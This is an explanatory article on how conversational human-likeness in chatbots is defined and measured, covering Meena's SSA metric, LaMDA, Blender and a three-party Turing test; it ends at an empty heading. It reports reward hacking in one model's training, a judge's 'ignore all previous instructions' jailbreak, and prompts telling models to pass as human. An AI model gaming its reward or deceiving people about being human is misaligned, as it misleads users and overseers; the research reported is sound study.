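# Conversational human-likeness in chatbots: how it is defined and measured, and whether it can be trained for directly

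## What it means for a chatbot to seem human

Conversational human-likeness is the degree to which a chatbot's side of a conversation resembles a person's or is mistaken for one. Nearly all chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. How human these systems seem matters to social scientists who use them in place of people in simulations, and to anyone who worries that people will trust a humanlike machine more than they should. People can often tell that they are chatting with a machine but find it harder to say how they can tell, and researchers have had similar trouble deciding what to measure.

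Suppose someone texts "failed my driving test again". A typical assistant might answer, "I'm sorry to hear that! Failing a driving test can be really disheartening, but many people need more than one attempt. Here are three things that might help: review the examiner's feedback, book a lesson on your weak spots, and practise under test conditions. Would you like help making a plan?" A friend might answer, "nooo. was it the roundabout".

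The friend's reply is five words long, compared with about fifty for the assistant's. The friend skips the capital letters and the question mark, and stretches a vowel instead of naming an emotion as the assistant does. The friend also refers to shared history (a roundabout that has gone badly before) and asks for the story instead of offering a remedy. The assistant repeats the sender's own words before adding anything.

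Researchers have measured several of these differences. In the experiment described in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and several small open models chatted in anonymous groups of four for three minutes at a time. The people averaged 5.3 words per message, while the models averaged more than three times that. The people also made about twice as many spelling errors. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found echoing too: every model trained to follow instructions reused more of the previous message's sentence structure than the matching human reply did. Some of this overlap is generic, since the models' replies also overlapped more than the human replies did with messages they were not answering.

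In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants real Reddit threads beside LLM-generated ones, then asked which cues had helped them tell the two apart. Among the 58 best judges, about half mentioned tone, meaning the absence of sarcasm, irony or humour. About a fifth mentioned overly polished formality, and nearly as many mentioned excessive agreement and a lack of personality. Some complained about length, although the researchers had told the models to match the word counts of the real comments.

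Such cues can also mislead. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils trying to identify the AI in a group chat voted out classmates whose spelling, capitalisation and grammar were correct. The stereotype that chatbots write formally may also be growing outdated. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write informal messages for a private German group chat, many of them imitating a particular student's style. Human readers still distinguished these from the students' own messages fairly well. Their judgments would correctly rank a pair containing one of each about 82% of the time.

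### Four meanings of "human-like"

Studies use the one word for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

The strictest definition is indistinguishability, meaning that judges cannot tell the system's messages from a person's. Tests of this kind descend from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. Their appeal is that each guess is either right or wrong, but the score depends on the judge as well as the system. Participants in the study by Bouleimen and colleagues mistook the generated thread for the human one 39% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) instead used a classifier trained to tell real social-media replies from generated ones. Its accuracy never fell below 85% when the models were prompted with standard methods.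 The two studies used different texts, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but text that fools a fair number of readers can evidently still differ from human writing in ways that a classifier reliably detects.

A questionnaire measures something else, namely how human the system seems to someone who may know perfectly well that it is a machine. The simplest kind has one question. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked users of character chatbots to place them on a seven-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely human-like". Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, split the impression into three dimensions. They worked from the responses of 373 people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions by how similarly people answer them. Alongside direct questions about humanness, they confirmed these indirect scales:

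| Dimension | What the indirect scales cover |
|---|---|
| Appearance | a global impression; specific human-like features |
| Capacity | feeling and desiring; communicating; choosing; thinking |
| Personality | competence; warmth; morality |

Ischen and colleagues recommend asking users both direct and indirect questions. A direct question measures what kind of thing the user thinks the chatbot is, while indirect questions measure the qualities the user attributes to it during the interaction. Someone might well credit a customer-service bot with warmth and competence but still call it a machine when asked directly.

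The number of dimensions researchers find in human-likeness depends on what they ask and whom they ask. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use LLMs for emotional support. They started with separate scales for understanding a user's feelings, sharing those feelings, and seeming like a person. Answers on the three scales were so highly correlated that the researchers merged them into a single factor, which they named "Humanlikeness". A chatbot could therefore score well on this factor largely by seeming empathetic, which raises a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the property it is named after.

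The third meaning concerns the text alone. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) ask whether a text is typical of a specific individual or of an abstract, impersonal source. "I love you!" sounds like a particular person, while "2 + 2 = 4" could come from any source. Among their example answers to a question about the capital of Malawi, the plain statement that it is Lilongwe has a low human-like tone, "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" a high one, and "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe" an extreme one. That last answer is human-like in the third sense but not in the first, since few people text "happy to help" to a friend, and Bouleimen and colleagues' best judges named excessive politeness as one of the giveaways.

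Finally, a chatbot can seem human through anthropomorphic behaviour, which means saying things that invite people to treat it as a person. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 such behaviours. They include claiming to be a person, to have a body or to have inner states, and building a relationship with the user, for example by expressing empathy or validating the user's feelings. A chatbot can do these things without writing the way a person would. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar. Its answer had headings and bullet points and did not look like a text from a friend, but it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" as if Claude had a human biology. A message can also read like a text from a friend without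 saying anything about its sender, as "nooo. was it the roundabout" does.

This last category has unclear boundaries. When *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) asked participants to find human-like behaviour in LLM outputs, at least one participant found some in about 80% of the examples, and participants tended to count any hint of subjectivity. One measure also cannot safely replace another. In a pilot study of three chatbots described in *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, users' impressions did not align well with an automatic anthropomorphism score.

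### Good conversation, and minds

A chatbot can converse well without seeming human. For Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of an open-weight model, people rated conversational replies on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Human-likeness is not on the list. The closest attribute is tone. The guidance for tone includes not being "robotic", but a reply can meet that standard and still plainly be a machine's.

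The fifty-word answer about the driving test does fairly well by these standards because it covers the problem and anticipates what the sender might need next, whereas the friend's answer offers no information. A developer who trains towards the nine attributes therefore has some reason to expect text that would not pass for a friend's. The raters' priorities shifted as the model improved. Coverage counted most when they compared early versions, but focus, meaning no tangents or filler, gained weight later, which would at least discourage the padding.

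Seeming human is also separate from having a mind. Ibrahim and colleagues study how users perceive a system, regardless of how it works internally. Ischen and colleagues' scale for the capacity to feel likewise measures how far users attribute that capacity to a chatbot, not whether the chatbot has it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, which summarizes a theory set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, distinguishes the AI system from the character whose lines it produces. One can discuss that character's psychology, as one can Hamlet's, without supposing that the character is real.

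### How a chatbot gets its manner

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as good as a random pick among 20 equally likely words. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any document in roughly the style it started in, whether that is a legal contract or a forum argument.

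The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model further to reproduce the replies in example conversations. This teaches it to answer a question, where a base model might have added more questions. It also teaches the style of the examples. *SCAR* (2024) found that replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo often kept to one structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while the structure of replies by human writers varied. A model trained on replies like GPT-3.5 Turbo's learns that structure as well as the facts in them.

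Further training then uses preferences or scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase a numerical reward. In one common form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

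The score often comes from an LLM judge, a language model that rates replies in place of people. In training Beam, Reflection AI had a judge compare each new reply with a fixed one under the nine attributes and return one of five verdicts, from strongly against to strongly in favour. LLM judges are better at detecting anthropomorphic behaviours than at telling who wrote a message. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human raters on whether a message contained a given behaviour about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge the German chat messages. Two of the models had written the machine-written messages, but none of the four labelled more than 16% of those messages as AI.

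An imperfect judge allows reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Reflection AI ran into this repeatedly. In the first version of Beam's conversational training, quality on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its judge. The company also had to penalise length because the judge favoured longer replies. A reward for sounding human could be hacked in the same way if a few typos were enough to raise it.

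The assistant style comes in large part from preferences for length and structure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents that preference models, which predict which of two replies people would choose, often favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. They can also favour lists where prose would suit better, and unnecessary technical jargon. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that recent reward models can overcorrect and penalise wordiness.

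Once a model has learned this style, the quality of its answers can depend on it. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested models under small restrictions, such as writing without commas. Instruction-tuned models could still write full answers but tended to produce much shorter, less helpful ones. Their unrestricted answers won between 77% and 100% of comparisons with the restricted ones. For base models, unrestricted answers won 45% to 59% of comparisons, which is close to half.

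A chatbot model can be worse at imitating people than the base model it was trained from. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, the replies hardest to detect came from base models, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found a base version of Llama 3.1 closest to human style in English. Cheng and colleagues found that LLM outputs have a more human-like tone than ordinary web text, and they credit the later stages of training for it. This is compatible with the other findings because "human-like" has a different meaning here. Later training makes the model sound like an individual speaker who says "I" and is glad to help, but that speaker is easy to recognise as a chatbot.

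Part of the gap depends on the role a model is asked to play. Ibrahim and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user in conversations with four assistants, one of which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On a standard five-point questionnaire, crowdworkers rated the simulated user 4.46 for human-likeness and the assistants 3.47 in the same dialogues. Instructions alone can evidently make a model seem considerably more human, though models trained as assistants still imitate real users poorly.

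Chatbots may become more human-like as models improve, without training aimed at that goal. The evidence on model size is mixed. *HAL* (2026) accepts that scale can improve perceived human-likeness but argues that this does not explain the effect or show developers how to produce it. Pagan and colleagues found no gain from size, although they tested only one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, against compact ones. Developers could instead train for human-likeness directly, using example conversations to imitate or a reward to maximise. They would then have to choose which of the four meanings to train for and find a measure of it that stays valid when models are trained to score well on it.

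## Meena (2020): rating replies as sensible and specific, and the case for scale

The view that chatbots become more human-like just by getting better at prediction goes back to Meena, a chatbot Google presented in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The only training objective was to lower its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word or part of a word. Many well-known chatbots of the time depended on hand-written rules or stored answers. To compare Meena with them, the researchers needed a measure of human-likeness that crowdworkers could apply to thousands of replies.

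### Two questions about each reply

Raters first decided whether a reply made sense, failing it if it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. A reply that failed was automatically marked as not specific. If it passed, raters decided whether it was specific to its context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific because it responds to the mention of tennis.

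Sensibleness is the percentage of replies that pass the first question, and specificity is the percentage that pass both. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages.

Raters are asked whether a reply is specific as well as sensible because a bot can score well on sensibleness with vague replies. Adiwardana and colleagues demonstrated this with GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, scored only 62%, although it was clearly more human-like. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so SSA correctly ranks DialoGPT higher, at 51% to GenericBot's 35%.

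The five replies below come from four bots, with the labels Adiwardana and colleagues report. The topic is favourite islands, and one speaker has just named Fiji.

| Message | Reply | Sensible | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would say Fiji" | "Fiji, yes! I've been there once..." (Meena) | yes | yes |
| "I would say Fiji" | "ok" (GenericBot) | yes | no |
| "I would say Fiji" | "I would have guessed 666." (Cleverbot) | no | no |
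| "I would say Fiji" | "Fiji is awesome! But I would say Fiji and Oceania are more popular..." (DialoGPT) | no | no |
| "Interesting, what's nice about it?" | "Just a beautiful place" (Meena) | yes | no |

If a single bot had written all five replies, its sensibleness would be 60% (three of five) and its specificity 20% (one of five), for an SSA of 40%. DialoGPT's reply mentions Fiji twice but gets no credit for specificity because it contradicts itself.

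Meena's first reply gets full marks even though Meena has never been to Fiji. Raters judged whether the words made sense as a reply, so a bot could gain credit by acting human. In other conversations, Meena said its name was Kimberly and claimed to surf regularly in southern Arizona, which has no coast.

### How Meena, its rivals and people scored

Adiwardana and colleagues ran two evaluations. In the static one, Meena, GenericBot, Cleverbot and DialoGPT replied to the same 1,477 conversational openings of one to three turns. Some came from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest. The fixed openings made bots easy to compare but limited the topics, so in the interactive evaluation crowdworkers chatted with a bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. The crowdworkers knew from the start that they were talking to a machine, unlike the judges in a Turing test. For a human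 baseline, Google volunteers chatted with one another.

In the interactive evaluation, people scored 86% and the full version of Meena scored 79%. Mitsuku, a five-time winner of the Loebner Prize, tied with Cleverbot at 56%. DialoGPT scored 48%, and XiaoIce, a Chinese-language chatbot, scored 31%. This score may be unfair to XiaoIce. Its developers built it to keep users engaged over the long term, and volunteers reported that it showed empathy and personality, neither of which raises an SSA score.

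Raters judged people's replies sensible 97% of the time but specific only 75% of the time, perhaps because people sometimes have nothing in particular to say.

To check SSA, the researchers also asked crowdworkers whether each reply in the static evaluation looked like one a human might give. Across the chatbots and the human baseline, SSA matched these judgments with an R² of 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

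Sensibleness alone fitted even better, at 0.99, while specificity fitted less well, at 0.89, so averaging the two made the match slightly worse than using sensibleness alone. Adiwardana and colleagues still preferred SSA to the direct question because, they argued, it was more objective and penalised dull replies. The near-perfect fit for sensibleness probably reflects how bad chatbots were in 2020. They differed mainly in how often they revealed that they were bots by saying something nonsensical, such as bringing up 666 in a conversation about Fiji.

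### The argument from perplexity

The most influential result was that versions of Meena with lower perplexity had higher SSA. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explain in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that the team tested eight versions, which differed in such things as the number of layers and the length of training. The correlation between perplexity and SSA had an R² of 0.93 in the interactive evaluation and 0.94 in the static one. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%.

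This was a surprise, because earlier automatic measures of chatbot quality had agreed poorly with human judgment. It was also convenient, because perplexity can be calculated without human raters and pretraining already lowers it. If lower perplexity brings higher SSA, and SSA tracks human-likeness, then developers need no special method for human-likeness and can keep improving prediction, for example with bigger models and more data. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that a human-level SSA was "potentially within reach" by this route, and Google planned to keep lowering perplexity through better algorithms, architectures, data and computing power.

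The argument rests on a reasonable intuition that a model good at predicting what people say next should be able to say it too. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) therefore treats perplexity on human conversations as a proxy for humanness, but warns that perplexity alone is a poor measure of the text a model generates.

The warning is needed because a model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into a reply. Meena drew 20 candidate replies at random and kept the most probable one. Asked why it liked the ocean, it could give varied answers about snorkelling or the sound of the sea. The researchers also tried beam search, which builds a reply by keeping the most probable partial sentences at each step, but it returned near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

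### Does better prediction bring human-likeness?

The eight points on the graph were all versions of one model trained on one dataset. Adiwardana and colleagues said it was "unclear whether the trend will continue" at lower perplexities. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots* (2021) credits them with showing the correlation "among numerous state-of-the-art chatbots", but the fit did not include the rival bots.

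Meena's own results also weaken the inference. The full version scored 79%, up from 72% for the best basic version, with no reduction in perplexity. Better decoding added two points, and most of the rest came from a rule that stopped Meena from repeating itself, which it had done towards the end of about a third of its conversations. These changes closed half of the 14-point gap between the best basic version and people without improving prediction.

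Facebook ran a more direct test within months. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, showed crowdworkers pairs of complete conversations, one with Meena and one with Facebook's chatbot, Blender, and asked, "Which speaker sounds more human?" With ordinary beam search, Blender's 2.7-billion-parameter model was judged more human in 46% of comparisons. When the same model had to make each reply at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, that rose to 65%, although its perplexity was unchanged.

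Roller and colleagues also built a 9.4-billion-parameter version. It predicted Reddit comments better than the smaller model, with a perplexity of 12.2 against 13.3, but its win rate of 66% was practically the same. A 2.7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to avoid overused phrases such as "do you have" had the highest win rate, 70%.

Google's next chatbot provides the best evidence on model size, because its developers tested it on the same 1,477 conversation openings as Meena. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compares models before and after fine-tuning. The SSA column averages the other two columns, and the human figures come from the Meena study.

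| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 2 billion parameters | 76.6% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained only, 137 billion | 80.2% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 billion | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 137 billion | 92.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

Making the pretrained model nearly 70 times larger raised its SSA by between three and four points, while fine-tuning the small model raised it by almost 17. The small fine-tuned model therefore scored well above the large one that had only learned to predict text. Size mattered more once the models were fine-tuned, adding about seven points.

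The largest pretrained LaMDA scored below the basic Meena, which had reached 72% on the same openings with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Different raters may explain some of the gap. The training data may matter too, since Meena was trained only on conversations, while half of LaMDA's pretraining data was web pages, code and Wikipedia. Later evidence doesn't support the case for scale either. *HAL* reports no clear relationship between a model's parameter count and how much it gains from training for human-likeness.

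To fine-tune LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers label replies as sensible, specific or interesting, then trained the model to predict those labels and rank its own candidate replies by them. They were therefore training the model on much the same criteria that they used to grade it. This is a good way to get sensible and specific replies, but it makes a high SSA weaker evidence of human-likeness in general.

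### Why SSA no longer separates people from models

By 2022 the measure left little room for improvement. The largest fine-tuned LaMDA had passed the human score from the Meena study. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) tested a Korean chatbot for older people living alone. The bot scored 85.75% in conversation, compared with 89.22% for people playing the same role, even though it took about 64% of its replies from a stock of vetted lines and generated only the rest.

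LaMDA's replies were specific 79% of the time, ten percentage points more often than people's. If human-likeness means resembling a person, a bot that is specific more often than people has overshot, and this could give it away. Under SSA, though, more specificity always raises the score, so a bot that never gave a vague reply like "that's nice" could outscore people.

Both replies to "failed my driving test again", the fifty-word answer with three tips and "nooo. was it the roundabout", make sense and fit the message. Both would presumably get full marks, yet almost anyone could tell which one a friend had sent. A chatbot could show the cues that judges now mention, such as polish, excessive agreement and a lack of humour, and still get a perfect SSA. This mattered less in 2020, because bots still failed at making sense.

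Adiwardana and colleagues had anticipated some of this, calling human-likeness "an incredibly broad and abstract concept" and suggesting that humour and empathy be added to the measure. Thoppilan and colleagues found that sensibleness and specificity were no longer enough even to judge quality. Their example was the advice that you throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it, which is sensible and specific but useless. They added ratings for interestingness, safety and groundedness (whether authoritative sources support a reply's factual claims).

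Roller and colleagues asked raters which speaker sounds more human, instead of using sensibleness and specificity as a proxy. This avoids having to decide in advance what human-likeness consists of. They objected that the Meena team had released neither its test openings nor the exact wording of its questions, and that people in the published chats knew which bot they were talking to, since some chats began with "Hi Meena!"

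Later researchers have mostly either asked judges to choose between a person and a model or built scores from the cues that distinguish the two. The score in *HAL* gives its largest positive weights to brief, casual replies and small typos. The item closest to specificity, building on the other person's message, has less than a quarter of the weight of brevity.

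## The three-party Turing test: judges choose between a person and a model

Unlike the crowdworkers who chatted with Meena, judges in a Turing test do not know which speaker is the person and which is the model. Each judge chooses what to ask, then names the speaker who seems human, based on their own idea of what a person sounds like.

### Turing's game and its descendants

Turing started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine's success was therefore to be compared with a man's success at the same pretence. Turing also predicted that, by around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.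 People often quote this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate prediction.

Later researchers mostly dropped the part about men and women. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, use what they describe as the most widely accepted version, in which a judge talks to one person and one machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. They acknowledge that Turing's paper is vague about the details, and that in places it has both the man and the machine posing as women. That would probably make the judge's task harder, because both would have to lie, while in the standard version only the machine does.

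Many studies simplify the test further by giving the judge a single partner, who may be a person or a machine. The largest had over 1.5 million players in two-minute chats. According to *Who are you?*, players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot. In another two-party study, by Jones, Bergen and colleagues, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time.

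Such percentages are hard to interpret, because a judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine. In a three-party test the judge has to choose between the two, so leniency doesn't help the machine, and a 50% rate means judges did no better than chance. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of relying on memory of how people talk. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

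### How Jones and Bergen ran their games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21. They then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The average age in this group was 39. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competitor.

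In each round, the judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to a machine. The judge wrote first in both and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers would not give it away. The judge then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice, but was not told whether it was right. The typical conversation had only eight messages, counting both sides.

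Each judge talked with four machines. Two were GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, each with a persona prompt: written instructions to play a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. Another was GPT-4.5 or LLaMa with a barer prompt that gave it no character to play. This prompt contained a notice that the model was entering a Turing test, the instruction "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human," recent news, the rules of the game and facts that the human competitors would know, such as the students' current courses.

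The fourth machine was a control, either GPT-4o with the barer prompt or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. A model could reach 50% because it imitates people very well or because the judges are guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to distinguish the two, since judges who were guessing would also pick ELIZA about half the time.

### Who won

A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. The table combines both groups of participants. Its 95% intervals are calculated from Jones and Bergen's counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

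| System | Games won | Win rate | 95% interval | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | 67–78% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, persona | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | 50–62% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 47 of 123 | 38.2% | 30–47% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 50 of 141 | 35.5% | 28–44% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 23.3% | 17–31% | 18% | 27% |
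| GPT-4o, no persona | 27 of 125 | 21.6% | 15–30% | 17% | 25% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual person as the human in almost three out of four games when it played an introverted young person, and they picked ELIZA in about one out of four.

Across all six systems, students picked out the human in 61% of games and Prolific participants in 47%. LLaMa's overall 56% averages a result well above half in one group and somewhat below half in the other. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time.

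The persona made more difference than the choice of model. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Without it, the two models scored about the same, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program some sixty years older. A statement like "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" is therefore incomplete unless it mentions the persona. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models because they did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so a typical pairing may well do worse.

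Jones and Bergen do not think that relying on a persona prompt undermines the pass. Any program needs instructions, they argue, and an LLM with none would fail trivially by saying that it is an AI. A developer could also train the same behaviour into the model so that it needed no prompt. That seems right as far as the model's abilities go, since GPT-4.5 could evidently produce the behaviour. But it could not work out which behaviour to produce, even though the barer prompt described the game. Whether newer models can is an open question, because GPT-5, the most recent model that Jones and Bergen tested, always had the persona.

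Turing's own forecast implies a lower threshold. If judges are right 70% of the time, they choose the machine the other 30%. Without a persona, both models exceeded 30% overall, but not against the students.

### How many games it takes

If judges could not tell the person from the model, each game would be a coin toss. LLaMa played 247 games with the persona. Over that many games, chance alone would put the win rate between about 44% and 56% in 95 out of 100 repeats of the experiment. LLaMa's win rate was 56.3%, almost exactly at the upper edge of that range.

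This range narrows with the square root of the number of games, *n*. A result of 56% reaches its edge when 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.06, which gives about 267 games. But a model whose true win rate is 56% will score below 56% about half the time, so an experiment of that size would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it in four experiments out of five takes

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) / 0.06)² ≈ 543 games.

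Here 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to the four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. By the same formula, 35 games are enough to tell 73% from 50%. GPT-4.5's result is therefore secure, but testing whether LLaMa beats real people would take about twice as many games as it played.

LLaMa passed under a criterion that Jones and Bergen registered in advance, which requires only that a model's win rate not be significantly below 50%. A small experiment makes passing easier, because fewer results count as significant. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students, and the interval around that result runs from 36% to 55%. This is consistent with the students having no ability to spot LLaMa, but also with their picking out the human more than 60% of the time.

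*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass based on far fewer games. The researchers expected Finnish judges to spot a language model because they thought Finland's language and culture would be harder to imitate. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Leaving out the undecided games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. This is good evidence that the model was not easy to spot, but fairly weak evidence that nobody could spot it.

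### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

The five-minute results had circulated as a preprint since 2025. For the version published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, Jones and Bergen added an experiment with 15-minute games, which judges could not end early. These conversations typically ran to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5 and kept the same persona. The 205 participants came from Prolific and played 396 games.

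GPT-5 won 59% of its games (interval 51% to 67%), LLaMa won 56% (interval 48% to 63%), and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed again, although GPT-5's lead over its human competitors was only marginally significant.

Longer conversations may still have helped the judges a little. LLaMa had won 65% of the games with a five-minute limit against Prolific participants, nine points more than it won here. That gap could be chance, but within those earlier games, too, judges were more accurate against LLaMa when a game lasted longer. GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 is the worse imitator, because the model and the time limit both changed.

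Fifteen minutes is still short. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or several hours, which would be closer to the conditions of a long-running scam. They also suggest using judges who are experts or have money at stake.

### What the judges asked, and what they went by

Turing imagined interrogators setting arithmetic and chess problems. When Jones and Bergen classified the judges' strategies in the five-minute games, only 12% of games involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. In 61%, the judge made small talk about the other party's day, job or personal details. Half of the games included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% the judge directly asked whether the other party was human.

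Judges were right most often when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's prompt. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The more popular approaches were less successful. Asking about human experiences was among the least successful, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

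The reasons judges gave were mostly about how the competitors conversed. The most common concerned linguistic style, such as a typo (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges could offer only a feeling ("can just tell"). One of the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict was that one of the two they were judging didn't know something any AI should know. To pass, a model therefore has to withhold much of its knowledge.

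This helps to explain how ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games. If all of those wins came from judges guessing at random, nearly half of the judges who met ELIZA must have been guessing, since about half of random guesses would be correct. But the reasons judges gave suggest that some of them were not guessing. Several picked ELIZA because it did not behave like the chatbots they knew, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Other judges surely did guess. Guessing would pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes LLaMa's pass look a little better than it should, but it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73%.

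Jones and Bergen also examined whether judges' age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use predicted how accurately they could tell the person from the model. None did so consistently across the two groups.

### More human than the humans

A perfect copy of a person would win half of its games, because judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73%, which means judges could detect a difference between it and the person but misread it. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. By the strictest definition of human-likeness, indistinguishability, GPT-4.5 with the persona arguably failed, and LLaMa came closer to succeeding because its lower score was nearer to 50%.

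In discussing this objection, Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare a competitor with their own ideas of how people and AIs write, rather than with actual people, so a machine can seem more like a person and less like an AI than a real person does. They add that if two people competed, one might regularly win by being chattier or funnier, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human.

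That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but the win rate still doesn't measure resemblance. In games between two people drawn at random from the same group, the average win rate must be 50%, since every win for one is a loss for the other. A system that wins 73% of its games is behaving like an unusually convincing participant, much as LaMDA was specific more often than people are. A higher win rate means a closer resemblance to people in general only up to 50%, and beyond that it means a better fit with what judges expect. Training a model to win as often as possible therefore trains it to fit judges' expectations.

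The result depends on the human competitors as well as the judges. The competitors were students earning course credit and paid Prolific workers, and nobody gave them a character to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 73% comes from the model and how much from a persona that would help anybody.

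Their argument that a machine could not win through slang and loose grammar alone is less persuasive. They reason that it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it meets. But if judges go largely by style, a machine that always writes in the expected style could do that with little else in its favour, because people write however they happen to write. The judges' reasons and the 37-point gain from a character description both suggest that style counted for a lot, though neither shows that it was all that mattered.

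### Reading a conversation instead of steering it

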